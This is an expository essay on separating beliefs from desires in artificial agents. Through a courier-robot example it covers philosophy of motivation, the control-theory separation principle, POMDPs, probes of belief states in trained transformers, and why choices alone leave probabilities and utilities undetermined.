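# Separating beliefs from desires in artificial agents, and what happens to motivation when a belief is given up

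## Beliefs, desires, and what it means to separate them

Philosophers, economists and programmers often explain an agent's actions in terms of its beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how things are, and should change when the evidence changes. Desires dispose the agent to bring something about. An artificial agent can have states that play these two roles whether or not it has a mind in any richer sense.

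A hospital courier robot is carrying blood to ward 4 only because it believes that an operation there needs the blood. Halfway down the corridor, it receives a message that the surgeons have cancelled the operation.

Could an engineer build, change or even find the part of the robot that represents the operation without touching the part that makes it pursue the good of patients? And what happens to the trip now that the robot has given up the one belief behind it? If the belief and the desire behind the trip are separate, removing the belief should end the trip and leave the desire unchanged. If they aren't, correcting the belief might not stop the trip, or it might damage the robot's desire for the good of patients.

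### Two directions of fit

The usual way of telling beliefs from desires goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) retells the story. If the shopping doesn't match the list, the mistake is in what the man did, but if the detective's record doesn't match the shopping, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record and desires are like the list. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", meaning that a belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. If the robot's map shows an open door where there is a wall, the map is wrong, but the robot's desire that the blood reach ward 4 is not wrong merely because the blood is still in the corridor.

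Michael Smith, a leading modern defender of Hume's view of motivation, tried to replace the metaphor with a claim about dispositions. On his account, when an agent has a perception with the content that *p* is false, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to survive and disposes the agent to make *p* true.

Sobel and Copp deny that this works as a definition. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The appearance would change the driver's mind only if the driver took it to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate is already a belief, so the definition uses the notion it was meant to explain. Some desires don't fit the definition either. A fair-weather fan wants the team to win but loses that desire once the team starts losing. Sobel and Copp also think it doesn't help to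 say that beliefs *ought* to match the facts, since that presupposes the difference between a state's being true and its being satisfied, which is what needs explaining.

The engineer who designed the courier needs no general definition of belief and desire, because she can point to the register that the sensors write to and the one that the planner reads its targets from. Someone who has to sort the internal states of a trained machine into beliefs and desires has a harder task. Whether a state changes to match a sensor reading depends on whether the machine trusts the sensor, which is one of the things the investigator is trying to find out.

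According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, or to things seeming good. The action-based theory suits a robot because it doesn't require feelings. But it defines desire partly in terms of belief, so the two concepts are partly entangled even before a robot is built.

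### From what the robot wants to what it does

A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Suppose the robot's final desire is that patients get the blood they need. A derived desire is one that an agent holds only because it believes that the object serves something else it desires. The robot wants the blood to be on ward 4 because it believes a patient there needs it, and it wants to reach the east lift because it believes the lift goes to ward 4. On the ordinary account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a rational agent that desires an end and concludes that a step would make the end more likely comes to desire the step, and desires it more strongly the more it wants the end and the more useful the step seems.

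An intention is a plan or action that the agent has settled on. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are a kind of state in their own right. Ordinary desires may influence what an agent does, but intentions control it. Intentions also resist reconsideration, because an agent with limited time cannot work out its best plan again at every moment. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) summarises this view. Once the robot has settled on the east lift, for example, it stops comparing lifts. This stability is useful, but it also means that the robot may continue its trip after the reason for the trip is gone.

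Beliefs also come in degrees. A degree of belief is a probability, such as the robot's 0.95 confidence that an operation on ward 4 needs the blood. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. With made-up figures, the robot's utilities might be these:

| | The operation needs the blood | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to ward 4 | 100 | −5 |
| Turn back | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of the probability of each state times the utility of doing the act in that state:

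EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Carrying on has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−5) = 94.75, against 0 for turning back, so the robot carries on.

Then the message arrives. Conditioning is the Bayesian rule for changing degrees of belief on learning a proposition: the new probability of anything is its old probability given what the agent has learned. Write *N* for "the operation needs the blood" and *C* for "the surgeons have cancelled". If the robot had given *C* a probability of 0.04, and *N* and *C* together a probability of 0.0004 (allowing for a message sent in error), then

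P_new(*N*) = P(*N* | *C*) = P(*N* and *C*) / P(*C*) = 0.0004 / 0.04 = 0.01

Carrying on is now worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−5) = −3.95, and the robot should turn back. The break-even probability is 1/21, a little under 0.05.

No number in the table changed, yet in an ordinary sense the robot did stop wanting to go to ward 4. The formal theory allows both. Bradley and List (2009) explain in *Desire-as-belief revisited* that, on the standard picture, the desire for a proposition that could come true in several ways is the sum of the desires for each of those ways, weighted by the agent's beliefs in them. The desire therefore changes whenever the weights change. Only the desire for a possible world specified in every detail is independent of belief. "Blood on ward 4" leaves many details open, including whether anyone there needs it, so the robot's desire for it depends on what the robot believes.

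### Reasons as pairs

Probabilities alone don't determine which action an agent should take; utilities are also needed. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, makes a similar point in philosophy, that belief alone does not move an agent to act. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes the strict form of the view, on which an agent may believe anything at all and still not be moved to act without a separate desire. On this view, a robot could have accurate beliefs about every operation in the building and still do nothing if it had no desires.

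*The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu 2009) divides the theory into two claims. The first is that action requires a desire, and requires no mental state beyond a desire and a belief about means to ends. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises include a desire. Sinhababu adds that motivation grows with both the strength of the desire and the subjective probability that the act will achieve its object, which is close to the multiplication in the formula above. He defends these claims only for human beings and leaves open that other agents might work differently, so his argument doesn't establish that a robot would be Humean.

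The theory that beliefs and desires together motivate action can be made true by defining "desire" broadly enough. Piper, in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis as claiming the right to use "desire" for the entire range of states that move us, in which case the theory is "surely true" and "maybe a trivial truth". Every robot that moves then has desires, and we learn nothing about how it is built by saying so. The theory is informative about a machine only when "desire" means something narrower, such as a state that persists after the machine learns that what it desires has not yet come about.

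Donald Davidson also explained reasons in terms of beliefs and desires in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). An agent's primary reason for an action combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. The robot favours actions that get blood to patients who need it, and it believes that this trip is one. Davidson held that this pair also causes the action, because an agent can have a reason, do what the reason favours, and still not have acted *for* that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), someone sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. That person may act on both reasons or on only one.

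Davidson's idea that a reason is a pair of mental states is now a minority view. When Othello deliberates about killing Desdemona, he thinks about what she has done, not about his own beliefs. On the opposing view, the robot's reason is the operation's need for blood, and between the surgeons' decision and the message it had only an apparent reason. The dispute changes little for the robot, because an agent can act on a consideration only while it believes it (or, some philosophers say, knows it). Whether the reason is the consideration or the pair of mental states, the robot can no longer act on it once the belief is gone.

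### Five senses of "separate"

Someone who claims that a robot's beliefs and desires are separate may mean any of the following:

1. Logical independence: no belief entails a desire.
2. Separate storage: beliefs and desires sit in different data stores.
3. Separability: an engineer can replace one while the other stays as it was and keeps its role.
4. Closure: one part has no access to the information held in the other.
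5. Identifiability: an observer can tell from behaviour which is which.

Philosophers who separate beliefs from desires mean that the two are logically independent. *Humeanism about Motivation* (Smith 2010) gives as the deeper objection to the Humean theory that Hume was wrong to think belief and desire are distinct existences. In the courier's case, it seems possible for a stock monitor in the blood bank to have exactly the same belief about ward 4 and no disposition to act on it, so the belief does not entail the desire. Opponents propose states that are both belief and desire, called "besires". Smith thought these incoherent because no state can have both directions of fit. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare answer that the two directions can attach to different contents. The belief that racism is wrong, for example, would bring with it a desire that there be less racism, without contradiction.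 Smith's remaining argument is then that besires are unnecessary, because they explain nothing that beliefs and desires do not.

A robot could contain a single state that works as both a belief and a desire. For example, the message "ward 4 needs blood" could switch on a flag that the robot's map displays as a fact and that also starts the motors. A Humean can reply that another machine might have used the flag only for the display. That is true, but an engineer wants to know whether she can correct the record in *this* machine without stopping the motors, and logical independence doesn't settle that.

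Separate storage of beliefs and desires is easy to verify, and it is normal in belief-desire-intention programs, which keep explicit lists of each. But it doesn't guarantee that a belief can be replaced without changing what the agent pursues. Suppose the courier keeps its beliefs in one file and its goals in another, and the goals file contains the line "deliver to location 4". If a technician loads a new map on which location 4 is now the laundry, the robot pursues something different, even though the goals file hasn't changed.

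In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's logic of intention, as Meyer and colleagues present it, belief and preference have separate operators, but a change of belief can still force a change of preference. Each agent has a set of worlds compatible with its beliefs and a set of preferred worlds, and the preferred worlds must come from among the believed ones. The agent therefore prefers whatever it believes. If the robot becomes convinced that the east lift is out of order, then the lift is out of order in every world the robot can prefer. Cohen and Levesque imposed this constraint to make preferences realistic, and the agent may still prefer that the lift work later.

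Separability requires more than storage, and it is the sense that matters most for building or correcting an agent. The courier's beliefs and desires are separable if an engineer can change "ward 4" to "ward 6" in its beliefs about the operation and it then goes to ward 6 in pursuit of the same end. Raising the value it places on laboratory samples should also send it elsewhere without changing its beliefs about the hospital. An agent that computes expected utility from a table like the one above meets both conditions by construction, provided the outcomes in the table are specific enough. Beliefs and desires can even share a file, as long as each line is tagged and nothing else in the program mixes the lines up. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a related claim about possible agents in general, that almost any final goal could go with almost any level of intelligence.

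Derived desires fail this test, as they should. The desire to have the blood on ward 4 exists only because of a belief, so replacing that belief should remove the desire. In a well-made courier, then, a change in beliefs changes the derived desires but not the final ones. This connects the two questions about the robot.

The idea of closure comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work on mental modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) defines a system as informationally encapsulated to the extent that it cannot draw on information stored elsewhere while it processes its inputs. In the standard example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently turned arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language worked this way, but not the central systems that settle beliefs and practical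 decisions. Later theorists such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers extended modules to those systems as well.

For the courier, closure is desirable in only one direction. The robot's desire to be useful should not raise its estimate of the probability that ward 4 needs blood, so there is a case for closing the estimating part off from the utilities. (The encyclopedia's entry has a related term, "cognitive impenetrability", which means insensitivity to centrally stored beliefs and utilities.) The part that chooses must stay open to the estimates. Otherwise, the robot would record the cancellation correctly and still go to ward 4, much as the lines still look unequal after they have been measured.

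Identifiability can fail even where an engineer could swap either part at will. Consider two couriers whose only options are to carry on or to turn back, with turning back worth 0 to both:

| | Probability that the operation needs the blood | Utility of carrying on if it does | Utility of carrying on if it does not | Expected utility of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.5 | 20 | −10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
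| Robot B | 0.2 | 50 | −6.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Robot A is more confident that the blood is needed and robot B cares more, but both carry on. They will also make the same choice after any further message, as long as they agree on how likely that message would be if the blood were needed and if it were not. Both robots have the same two products of probability and utility, and the message multiplies them by the same two factors. Someone watching from the corridor therefore can't tell A from B, even though an engineer could overwrite either robot's probability without changing its utilities.

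When two descriptions of a robot's beliefs and desires both fit its behaviour, whether one of them is the right one depends on one's view of the mind. Functionalists take a desire to be an internal state with certain causes and effects, so they can settle the question by looking inside the robot. Interpretationists hold that an agent has a desire by virtue of behaving in ways that make it legitimate to interpret it as having one. Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats an entity as if it were a rational agent and infers its beliefs and desires from that assumption, also starts from behaviour. If both descriptions fit everything the robot does and would do, an interpretationist has little ground for calling one of them right. Someone can usually look inside a robot, but the internal states of a trained machine may not be labelled as beliefs or desires.

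### One reason or two

The courier robot's sole reason for the trip is its belief that the operation needs the blood. That belief is the one without which nothing in the robot's beliefs and final desires would favour the trip. The definition covers everything the robot believes and finally desires, including what it didn't consider when it set out. If beliefs come in degrees, "favour" has to mean "favour on balance". After the message, the robot still gives a probability of 0.01 to the operation's needing the blood, so it still has some reason to carry on, but not enough.

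Motivational consistency means that an agent stops pursuing an action when all the support for that action rested on beliefs the agent has given up. Hume thought that human passions do something like this on their own once people see their mistake. The courier is consistent in this sense if it turns back or does whatever else its remaining beliefs and final desires support.

A second courier robot is also carrying blood to the operation on ward 4, but it believes that the ward's emergency refrigerator is short of the same blood type too. When the surgeons cancel the operation, it loses one reason for the trip and keeps the other. If restocking the refrigerator is worth the trip, the robot should carry on, and it violates nothing by doing so. A nurse who sees both robots pass after the cancellation can't tell them apart by sight, even though one may have a good reason to continue and the other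 may have failed to respond to the news.

The second courier may keep going for some cause other than its remaining reason. Suppose it had both reasons but set out on the first alone, as the person with the hoover might, and now keeps moving because nobody cleared a route instruction. Motivational consistency is a condition on support, so the robot satisfies it, but only by luck. This would become clear if the robot kept going after someone restocked the refrigerator and told it so.

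An agent that recalculated every expected utility at every step, using its current probabilities and its utilities for complete outcomes, would never act on a belief it had given up. Real agents save effort by storing what they have worked out, such as a derived goal, a choice of lift or a route. An agent can keep acting on a stored item after giving up the belief that justified it, unless something in the agent links the two.

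## When the best policy splits into estimating and choosing

A courier that looks up its utilities in a table has separable beliefs and desires because an engineer built it that way. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, gives a reason to do so. A robot that sees the world only through noisy sensors needs a policy, which is any rule that picks its next action from its past readings and actions. Many policies contain nothing resembling a belief. But for an important class of problems, an engineer can build the best possible policy from two parts that she designs independently. One part estimates the state of the world, and the other chooses the action that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. Control theorists call this the separation principle.

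### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem

The cleanest case is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. The state of the world at time *t* is a list of numbers xₜ, such as the courier's position and speed. The state changes, and the sensors report on it, as follows:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

yₜ = C xₜ + vₜ

Here u is the action and y is the sensor reading. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, B describes how actions affect it, and C describes what the sensors pick up. The disturbances w and v are normally distributed. The robot has to minimise the expected total, over all time steps, of xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ, where Q sets the penalty for being away from the target and R sets the penalty for effort.

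The estimating part is the Kalman filter. It predicts the new state from the last estimate and the last action, and then moves the prediction towards the reading:

prediction = A x̂ₜ₋₁ + B uₜ₋₁

x̂ₜ = prediction + Kₜ (yₜ − C × prediction)

This is conditioning in the linear-Gaussian case. The Kalman gain K sets how far a surprising reading moves the estimate. The robot then chooses its action with a single multiplication, uₜ = −Lₜ x̂ₜ, using the same control gain L it would use if it could see the state perfectly.

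| | Depends on | Does not depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman gain K | A, C, the amount of noise, the initial uncertainty | Q and R, which say what the robot wants |
| Control gain L | A, B, Q, R, the time remaining | the sensors, the noise, the readings |

The proof in the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) rewrites the expected cost as a term the policy cannot affect plus a nonnegative square. The robot minimizes the square by using its expectation of the state in place of the true state. The error in that expectation averages to zero given the readings, so it adds only a fixed penalty for uncertainty.

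According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), early proofs often overlooked that a nonlinear policy can make the signals non-Gaussian. That paper proves the separation principle for a wider class of noise. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) attributes the principle to the linear dynamics and quadratic cost, with no need for a Gaussian starting state. *A Separation Principle for Conditional Mean-Field Type Linear Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Guo and Wang, 2025) extends it to systems that switch at random between regimes the controller can observe.

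### One correction in a corridor

Suppose the courier has drifted an unknown x centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre line and can make one sideways correction u. The penalty is (x + u)² + u², which weights ending up off-centre and effort equally. Before reading its sensor, the courier expects x to be 0, with a variance of 4. The sensor has a noise variance of 1 and reads 3.

The Kalman gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A variance of 0.8 remains. The expected cost of a correction u is then

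(2.4 + u)² + 0.8 + u² = 2(u + 1.2)² + 3.68

and the best action is −1.2, a move of 1.2 cm to the left. In general, if effort has weight r, the control gain is 1 / (1 + r), which is 0.5 here. An engineer can now change one thing at a time:

| Change | Estimate | Control gain | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Effort counts three times as much | 2.4 | 0.25 | −0.6 |
| Sensor noise variance is 4 instead of 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
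| Each unit of effort moves the robot twice as far | 2.4 | 0.4 | −0.96 |

The robot's estimate and objective are separable in the way an engineer would hope. Tripling the weight on effort changes the objective without affecting the estimate, while making the sensor noisier changes the estimate but not the gain.

The last row doesn't fit a clean split between beliefs and desires. The robot's model of how far it moves per unit of effort is a belief, because it concerns a matter of fact, but it affects the gain and not the estimate. The theorem separates beliefs about the current state from everything else, so the control gain combines the robot's desires with its beliefs about what its actions do. A stored gain, like a stored route, can therefore stay the same after the robot gives up a belief used to compute it.

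The remaining variance of 0.8 raises the expected cost but does not change the action. The robot acts exactly as it would if it knew that x was 2.4. Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence, and few problems outside the LQG family have it.

### When a best guess is not enough

Ward 4 either needs the blood or doesn't, and nothing about that is linear or quadratic. The more general framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of hidden states, a probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a turns state s into s′, a probability Z(o | s′, a) of then observing o, and a reward R(s, a). Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, set out the standard theory. The agent's belief state b gives a probability to every hidden state, and the agent updates it in two steps, first predicting and then correcting:

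b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / P(o | b, a)

The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An agent that skips the prediction gets the wrong answer whenever the world can change between observations.

The belief state is a sufficient statistic: it keeps everything in the history that matters for choosing well. If two different histories lead the courier to the same probabilities, the same action is best after both, so the robot can throw the history away. Its own belief state then becomes the state of a new decision problem, one that it can observe completely. The value of a belief state in this new problem satisfies the Bellman equation,

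V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where γ discounts later rewards and b′ is the updated belief state after action a and observation o. Estimating and choosing still come apart, but the estimating part now has to hand over the whole distribution.

The courier's earlier utilities (100 for a needed delivery, −5 for a wasted trip, 0 for turning back) show why. Suppose the robot's probability that the blood is needed is 0.3. If it acted on its best guess, that nobody needs the blood, it would turn back. But carrying on has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−5) = 26.5.

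Suppose the robot can also call the ward and learn the truth before deciding, with a penalty of 2 for calling. Calling has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 − 2 = 28, more than either alternative. A robot that already knew the answer would never call, so a robot that always treated its best guess as certain would never call either. Actions in a POMDP can change both the world and what the agent will learn, which control theorists call the dual effect. The LQG problem has no dual effect because no action can change the robot's future uncertainty.

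The dual effect gives desires some influence over beliefs. Suppose a second courier assigns a wasted trip a utility of −1 instead of −5. Its expected utility from carrying on is 29.3, so it doesn't call and its probability stays at 0.3, while the first courier calls and finds out the truth. The robots' beliefs now differ because of their desires. But neither robot's updating rule contains a utility, and the same message from the ward would move both to the same probability.

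### Deriving beliefs and desires

Fernando Rosas, a researcher at XOR Labs and the University of Sussex, uses these results to argue that we need not assume the belief-desire picture. In *The separation principle: where do beliefs and desires come from?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, he starts from the problem of finding the policy that earns the most reward, which is stated purely in terms of behaviour and doesn't mention beliefs. One can always build an optimal solution from an inference part and a control part, with Bayesian beliefs passing between them. Rosas identifies the inference part with the agent's beliefs and the control part with its desires, because only the control part depends on the reward.

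An earlier post, *Feedback is central to agency*, has a similar idea and describes what a car would have to do without the split. It would search through combinations of explanations and plans ("perhaps there are two vehicles ahead and we should brake"), keep all its sensor data permanently, and repeat computationally heavy perceptual work throughout the search. The post also points out that trees adapt well to their surroundings without this split.

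Rosas adds two caveats. First, the reward is given from the start, so the argument explains why desires can be separate from beliefs, but not why an agent has desires. Second, the theorems describe one way to build an optimal agent, and a network that learns a whole policy at once need not organise itself into a filter and a planner. Some theories of the mind also reject the division. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) contrasts LQG control with active inference, in which perception and action both reduce a single measure of surprise and are often described as inseparable.

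Two of Rosas's other claims need qualifying. He writes that only the inference part needs revising if the environment changes and the goals don't. This is true for the noisier sensor in the corridor but not for the stronger motor. In a POMDP, even a change of sensor can alter the best policy, because a call to the ward is worth less when the nurse's answers are unreliable. He also expects any agent close to optimal to compute something as informative as the full posterior, but the theorem proves only that the posterior is enough, not that it is necessary. For example, a courier that can only carry on or turn back just needs to know whether its probability is above 1/21.

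Engineers can impose the split on a system that lacks it. Chattopadhayay and Halder observe that a language model acting on a text log may respond differently to two logs that support the same posterior, just because the wording differs. Their engine keeps the posterior outside the language model and shows the model only the posterior. This improved rewards, calibration and consistency on two test problems, but someone has to supply an accurate model of the environment. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) instead has one language model write down claims with verbal degrees of confidence and another act on them, and trains the two together on a shared reward. This design stores the claims separately from the policy, but the shared reward could push them towards whatever helps the policy.

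### Reading a machine as if it had beliefs

One can also start with a finished machine and work out what problem it might be solving. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) assigns each internal state of a machine a probability distribution over hidden states. The assignment is consistent if, after every input, the new state's distribution is the Bayesian update of the old one. If the machine's actions are also optimal given those distributions and some reward, the machine can be interpreted as an agent that solves the POMDP. The beliefs don't have to be true, so a courier could pass this test with beliefs about a ward that doesn't exist. The test also requires exact Bayesian updating, which rules out most real machines.

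McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, look only at behaviour and find that every system has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of a goal and beliefs. Most systems have many such interpretations, which matters when inferring desires from choices.

Their framework also mixes the two in an odd way. If the agent wants some success to happen at least once, an observer may have to update the agent's supposed beliefs as though success had not yet happened, even if it has, to keep the interpretation consistent over time. If the courier only wants blood to reach ward 4 once, nothing it does after the blood arrives matters, so it loses nothing by planning as though the blood were still missing. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating value-laden filtering. They can always construct an equivalent interpretation that updates in the ordinary way,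 but when memory is limited even value-laden updating can fail.

### Wrong models and limited computers

Most realistic POMDPs are too hard to solve exactly. With a finite horizon, the task is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists expect any exact algorithm to be impractically slow on some cases. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every case. Real agents therefore approximate, and the best way to estimate can then depend on the flaws in how the agent chooses, and vice versa.

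Suppose the sensor in the corridor example really has a noise variance of 4, but the software uses 1 and the designer can't change it. The estimate is then 2.4 when it should be 1.5. The designer can still get the right action by raising the weight on effort from 1 to 2.2, since −2.4 / 3.2 = −0.75, and the same weight gives the right action for every reading. The robot then acts correctly with a false belief and a distorted desire. If a technician later corrects only the noise figure, the action becomes −1.5 / 3.2, or about −0.47, which is too small. Training that scores only actions can leave errors that cancel in this way, and correcting the belief alone would then make the behaviour worse.

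An agent with limited computation also has reason to track only what matters to its task. Replying to a commenter, Rosas agreed that estimating the full state can be wasteful. But if a courier has tracked only blood and an engineer then raises the value it places on laboratory samples, the courier will have no beliefs about samples to act on.

It can also be hard to tell which beliefs matter. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with two unknowns and a signal that reveals only whether they match. For the courier, the signal might be a lamp that lights up when the ward needs blood or, if it was wired backwards, when the ward doesn't. The robot's goals don't involve the wiring itself, but if the robot drops its belief about the wiring, it can no longer learn anything from the lamp.

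*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares ways of compressing belief states for learned policies on eight tasks. The encodings that preserved the belief most accurately were not always the most useful for control. Fitting the encoding to the task greatly improved performance in some cases, but hurt it when the encoding discarded uncertainty that the agent needed to decide what to find out. A courier that stored only its best guess would have the same problem. It would record probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01 both as "not needed", although only the first justifies a call.

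### Belief states in trained networks

Experiments can test whether trained networks form belief states anyway. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They generated sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three symbols. They then trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next symbol. Because they knew the process, they could compute the exact posterior over the hidden states after any sequence. These posteriors form a fractal when plotted in a triangle.

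They then fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal activations to the posteriors. The map's output reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which posterior belonged to which sequence, the pattern collapsed to a point.

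A second process produced two random bits followed by a third that depended on both. Many of its 36 belief states call for the same next-symbol prediction, so a network could have merged them without predicting the next symbol any worse. This network kept them separate, and distances between its internal states matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The belief states were spread over several layers, with none containing them all.

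Finding a belief state in the activations does not prove that the network uses it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network by shifting its activations to represent a different belief and comparing its predictions with the correct ones for that belief. When they shifted along directions found by ordinary regression, the method Shai and colleagues had used, the predictions barely changed and the error was 0.214. Ordinary regression divides by how much the activations vary along each direction, so it can put huge weight on directions that barely vary and don't affect the network's predictions. When Emneby and colleagues penalised large weights, the regression decoded the posteriors less accurately, but the error after shifting fell to 0.00195. The network therefore does use a belief state, and an experimenter can overwrite it, but not by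 shifting along the directions that decode it best.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures* (2025) finds that the architecture of transformers makes them depart from Bayes' rule in predictable ways. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds related structure in a large language model given artificial input. Llama 3.2 processed around a hundred numbers drawn from an unknown distribution and represented what it had inferred about the distribution along curved surfaces in its activations. Levinson (2026) treats it as an open question whether such structures also appear with ordinary text, and has developed a method for searching for them in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

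All these networks learned to predict, so they are evidence only about estimating. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports that the internal states of agents that learn from reward came closer to the Bayesian ideal when the agents also had a part trained to predict their observations.

Li and colleagues took networks that already had belief states and trained them further on a reward that depended on only part of the hidden state. After training on example answers, the rest of the hidden state was still almost as easy to decode wherever it affected the next symbol (98% of its original level), but the networks' decisions responded to it only 15% as strongly as before. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the original network earned the same reward and did not weaken that response. Beliefs were erased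 only for distinctions that affected neither the reward nor the next symbol, and only after 50,000 steps of training that steadily shrank unused weights.

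## Why choices alone do not show what is belief and what is desire

The experimenters who overwrote a network's belief state could look inside the network, but an observer often sees only an agent's choices. Those choices can't show how much of the agent's behaviour comes from its beliefs and how much from its desires. Robots A and B, which made the same choices with different probabilities and utilities, illustrate a general result about agents that maximise expected utility.

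*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a forum post, gives a human example. Two philanthropists, April and Autumn, used to fund malaria prevention and now fund AI alignment research. April has come to think that the research is 10% likely to work, and she values success at 10 billion lives saved. Autumn still thinks it is only 0.001% likely to work, but new moral arguments have led her to value success at 100 trillion lives saved. The research has the same expected value for both, a billion lives saved, so they make the same grants, although April changed a belief and Autumn changed a desire.

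### Moving a factor from utility to probability

Let *w* stand for a state of the world that the agent's action doesn't affect. Pick any positive number f(*w*) for each state, multiply the state's probability by it, and divide every utility in that state by it:

P′(*w*) = P(*w*) × f(*w*) / Z

U′(*a*, *w*) = U(*a*, *w*) / f(*w*)

Here Z is the sum of P(*w*) × f(*w*) over all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The factor cancels when the agent works out an expected utility:

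EU′(*a*) = Σ P′(*w*) × U′(*a*, *w*) = (1/Z) × Σ P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*) = EU(*a*) / Z

Z is positive and the same for every action, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. Since f can be any positive number, the observer can give a state any probability strictly between 0 and 1 and then find utilities that fit the choices.

Take two versions of the courier, for which staying put is worth 0 in either state. The second comes from the first by setting f to 1.6 if there is an operation and 0.4 if there isn't:

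| | Probability of an operation | Utility of delivering if there is one | Utility of delivering if there is not | Expected utility of delivering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 10 | −4 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Agent 2 | 0.8 | 6.25 | −10 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Both deliver. Now suppose a porter reports that the surgeons have gone home, and that this report is four times as likely if there is no operation. Agent 1's odds on an operation go from 1:1 to 1:4, a probability of 0.2, so delivering is now worth 2 − 3.2 = −1.2. Agent 2's odds go from 4:1 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5, so delivering is worth 3.125 − 5 = −1.875. Both therefore stay. As with robots A and B, more evidence won't make the two agents choose differently as long as they agree on how likely that evidence is in each state.

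### Exchanging the parts

An engineer can tell the two agents apart by copying agent 1's probability into agent 2. Before the porter's report, this hybrid values delivering at 0.5 × 6.25 − 0.5 × 10 = −1.875, so it stays, although both original agents deliver. The opposite hybrid, with agent 2's probability and agent 1's utilities, values delivering at 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 before the report. After the report, the value falls to 3, so this hybrid still delivers even though both original agents stay.

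Choices therefore hide a difference that matters to anyone who wants to correct one part of the machine. It mattered for the courier, whose wrong noise figure and distorted effort weight cancelled out. The ambiguity is also one argument for the obliqueness thesis, which denies that agents divide neatly into belief-like and value-like parts. But agents 1 and 2 do divide neatly, and their choices are still ambiguous.

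Philosophers disagree about whether there is a real difference here. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contrasts constructivists, for whom probabilities are just a way of representing patterns in an agent's preferences, with realists, who think that degrees of belief help to cause those preferences. A constructivist has no reason to distinguish agent 1 from agent 2. The paper defends a form of realism on which beliefs and utilities are independent causes, so that any admissible probabilities can go with any admissible utilities, as in the hybrids. It also separates real differences from differences of notation. Multiplying all of an agent's probabilities by ten while leaving its utilities alone changes only the notation, like giving a length in decimetres instead of metres. Moving from agent 1 to agent 2 changes how likely the operation is relative to its absence, so it is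 more than a change of notation.

However, the exchange shows only that the two robots differ, not which numbers are correct for either. If an observer multiplies both robots' probabilities by the same factor and divides both robots' utilities by it, the new description still correctly predicts what both originals and both hybrids do. To choose between the descriptions, the observer needs something whose utility or probability is already known.

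### Outcomes that are worth the same in every state

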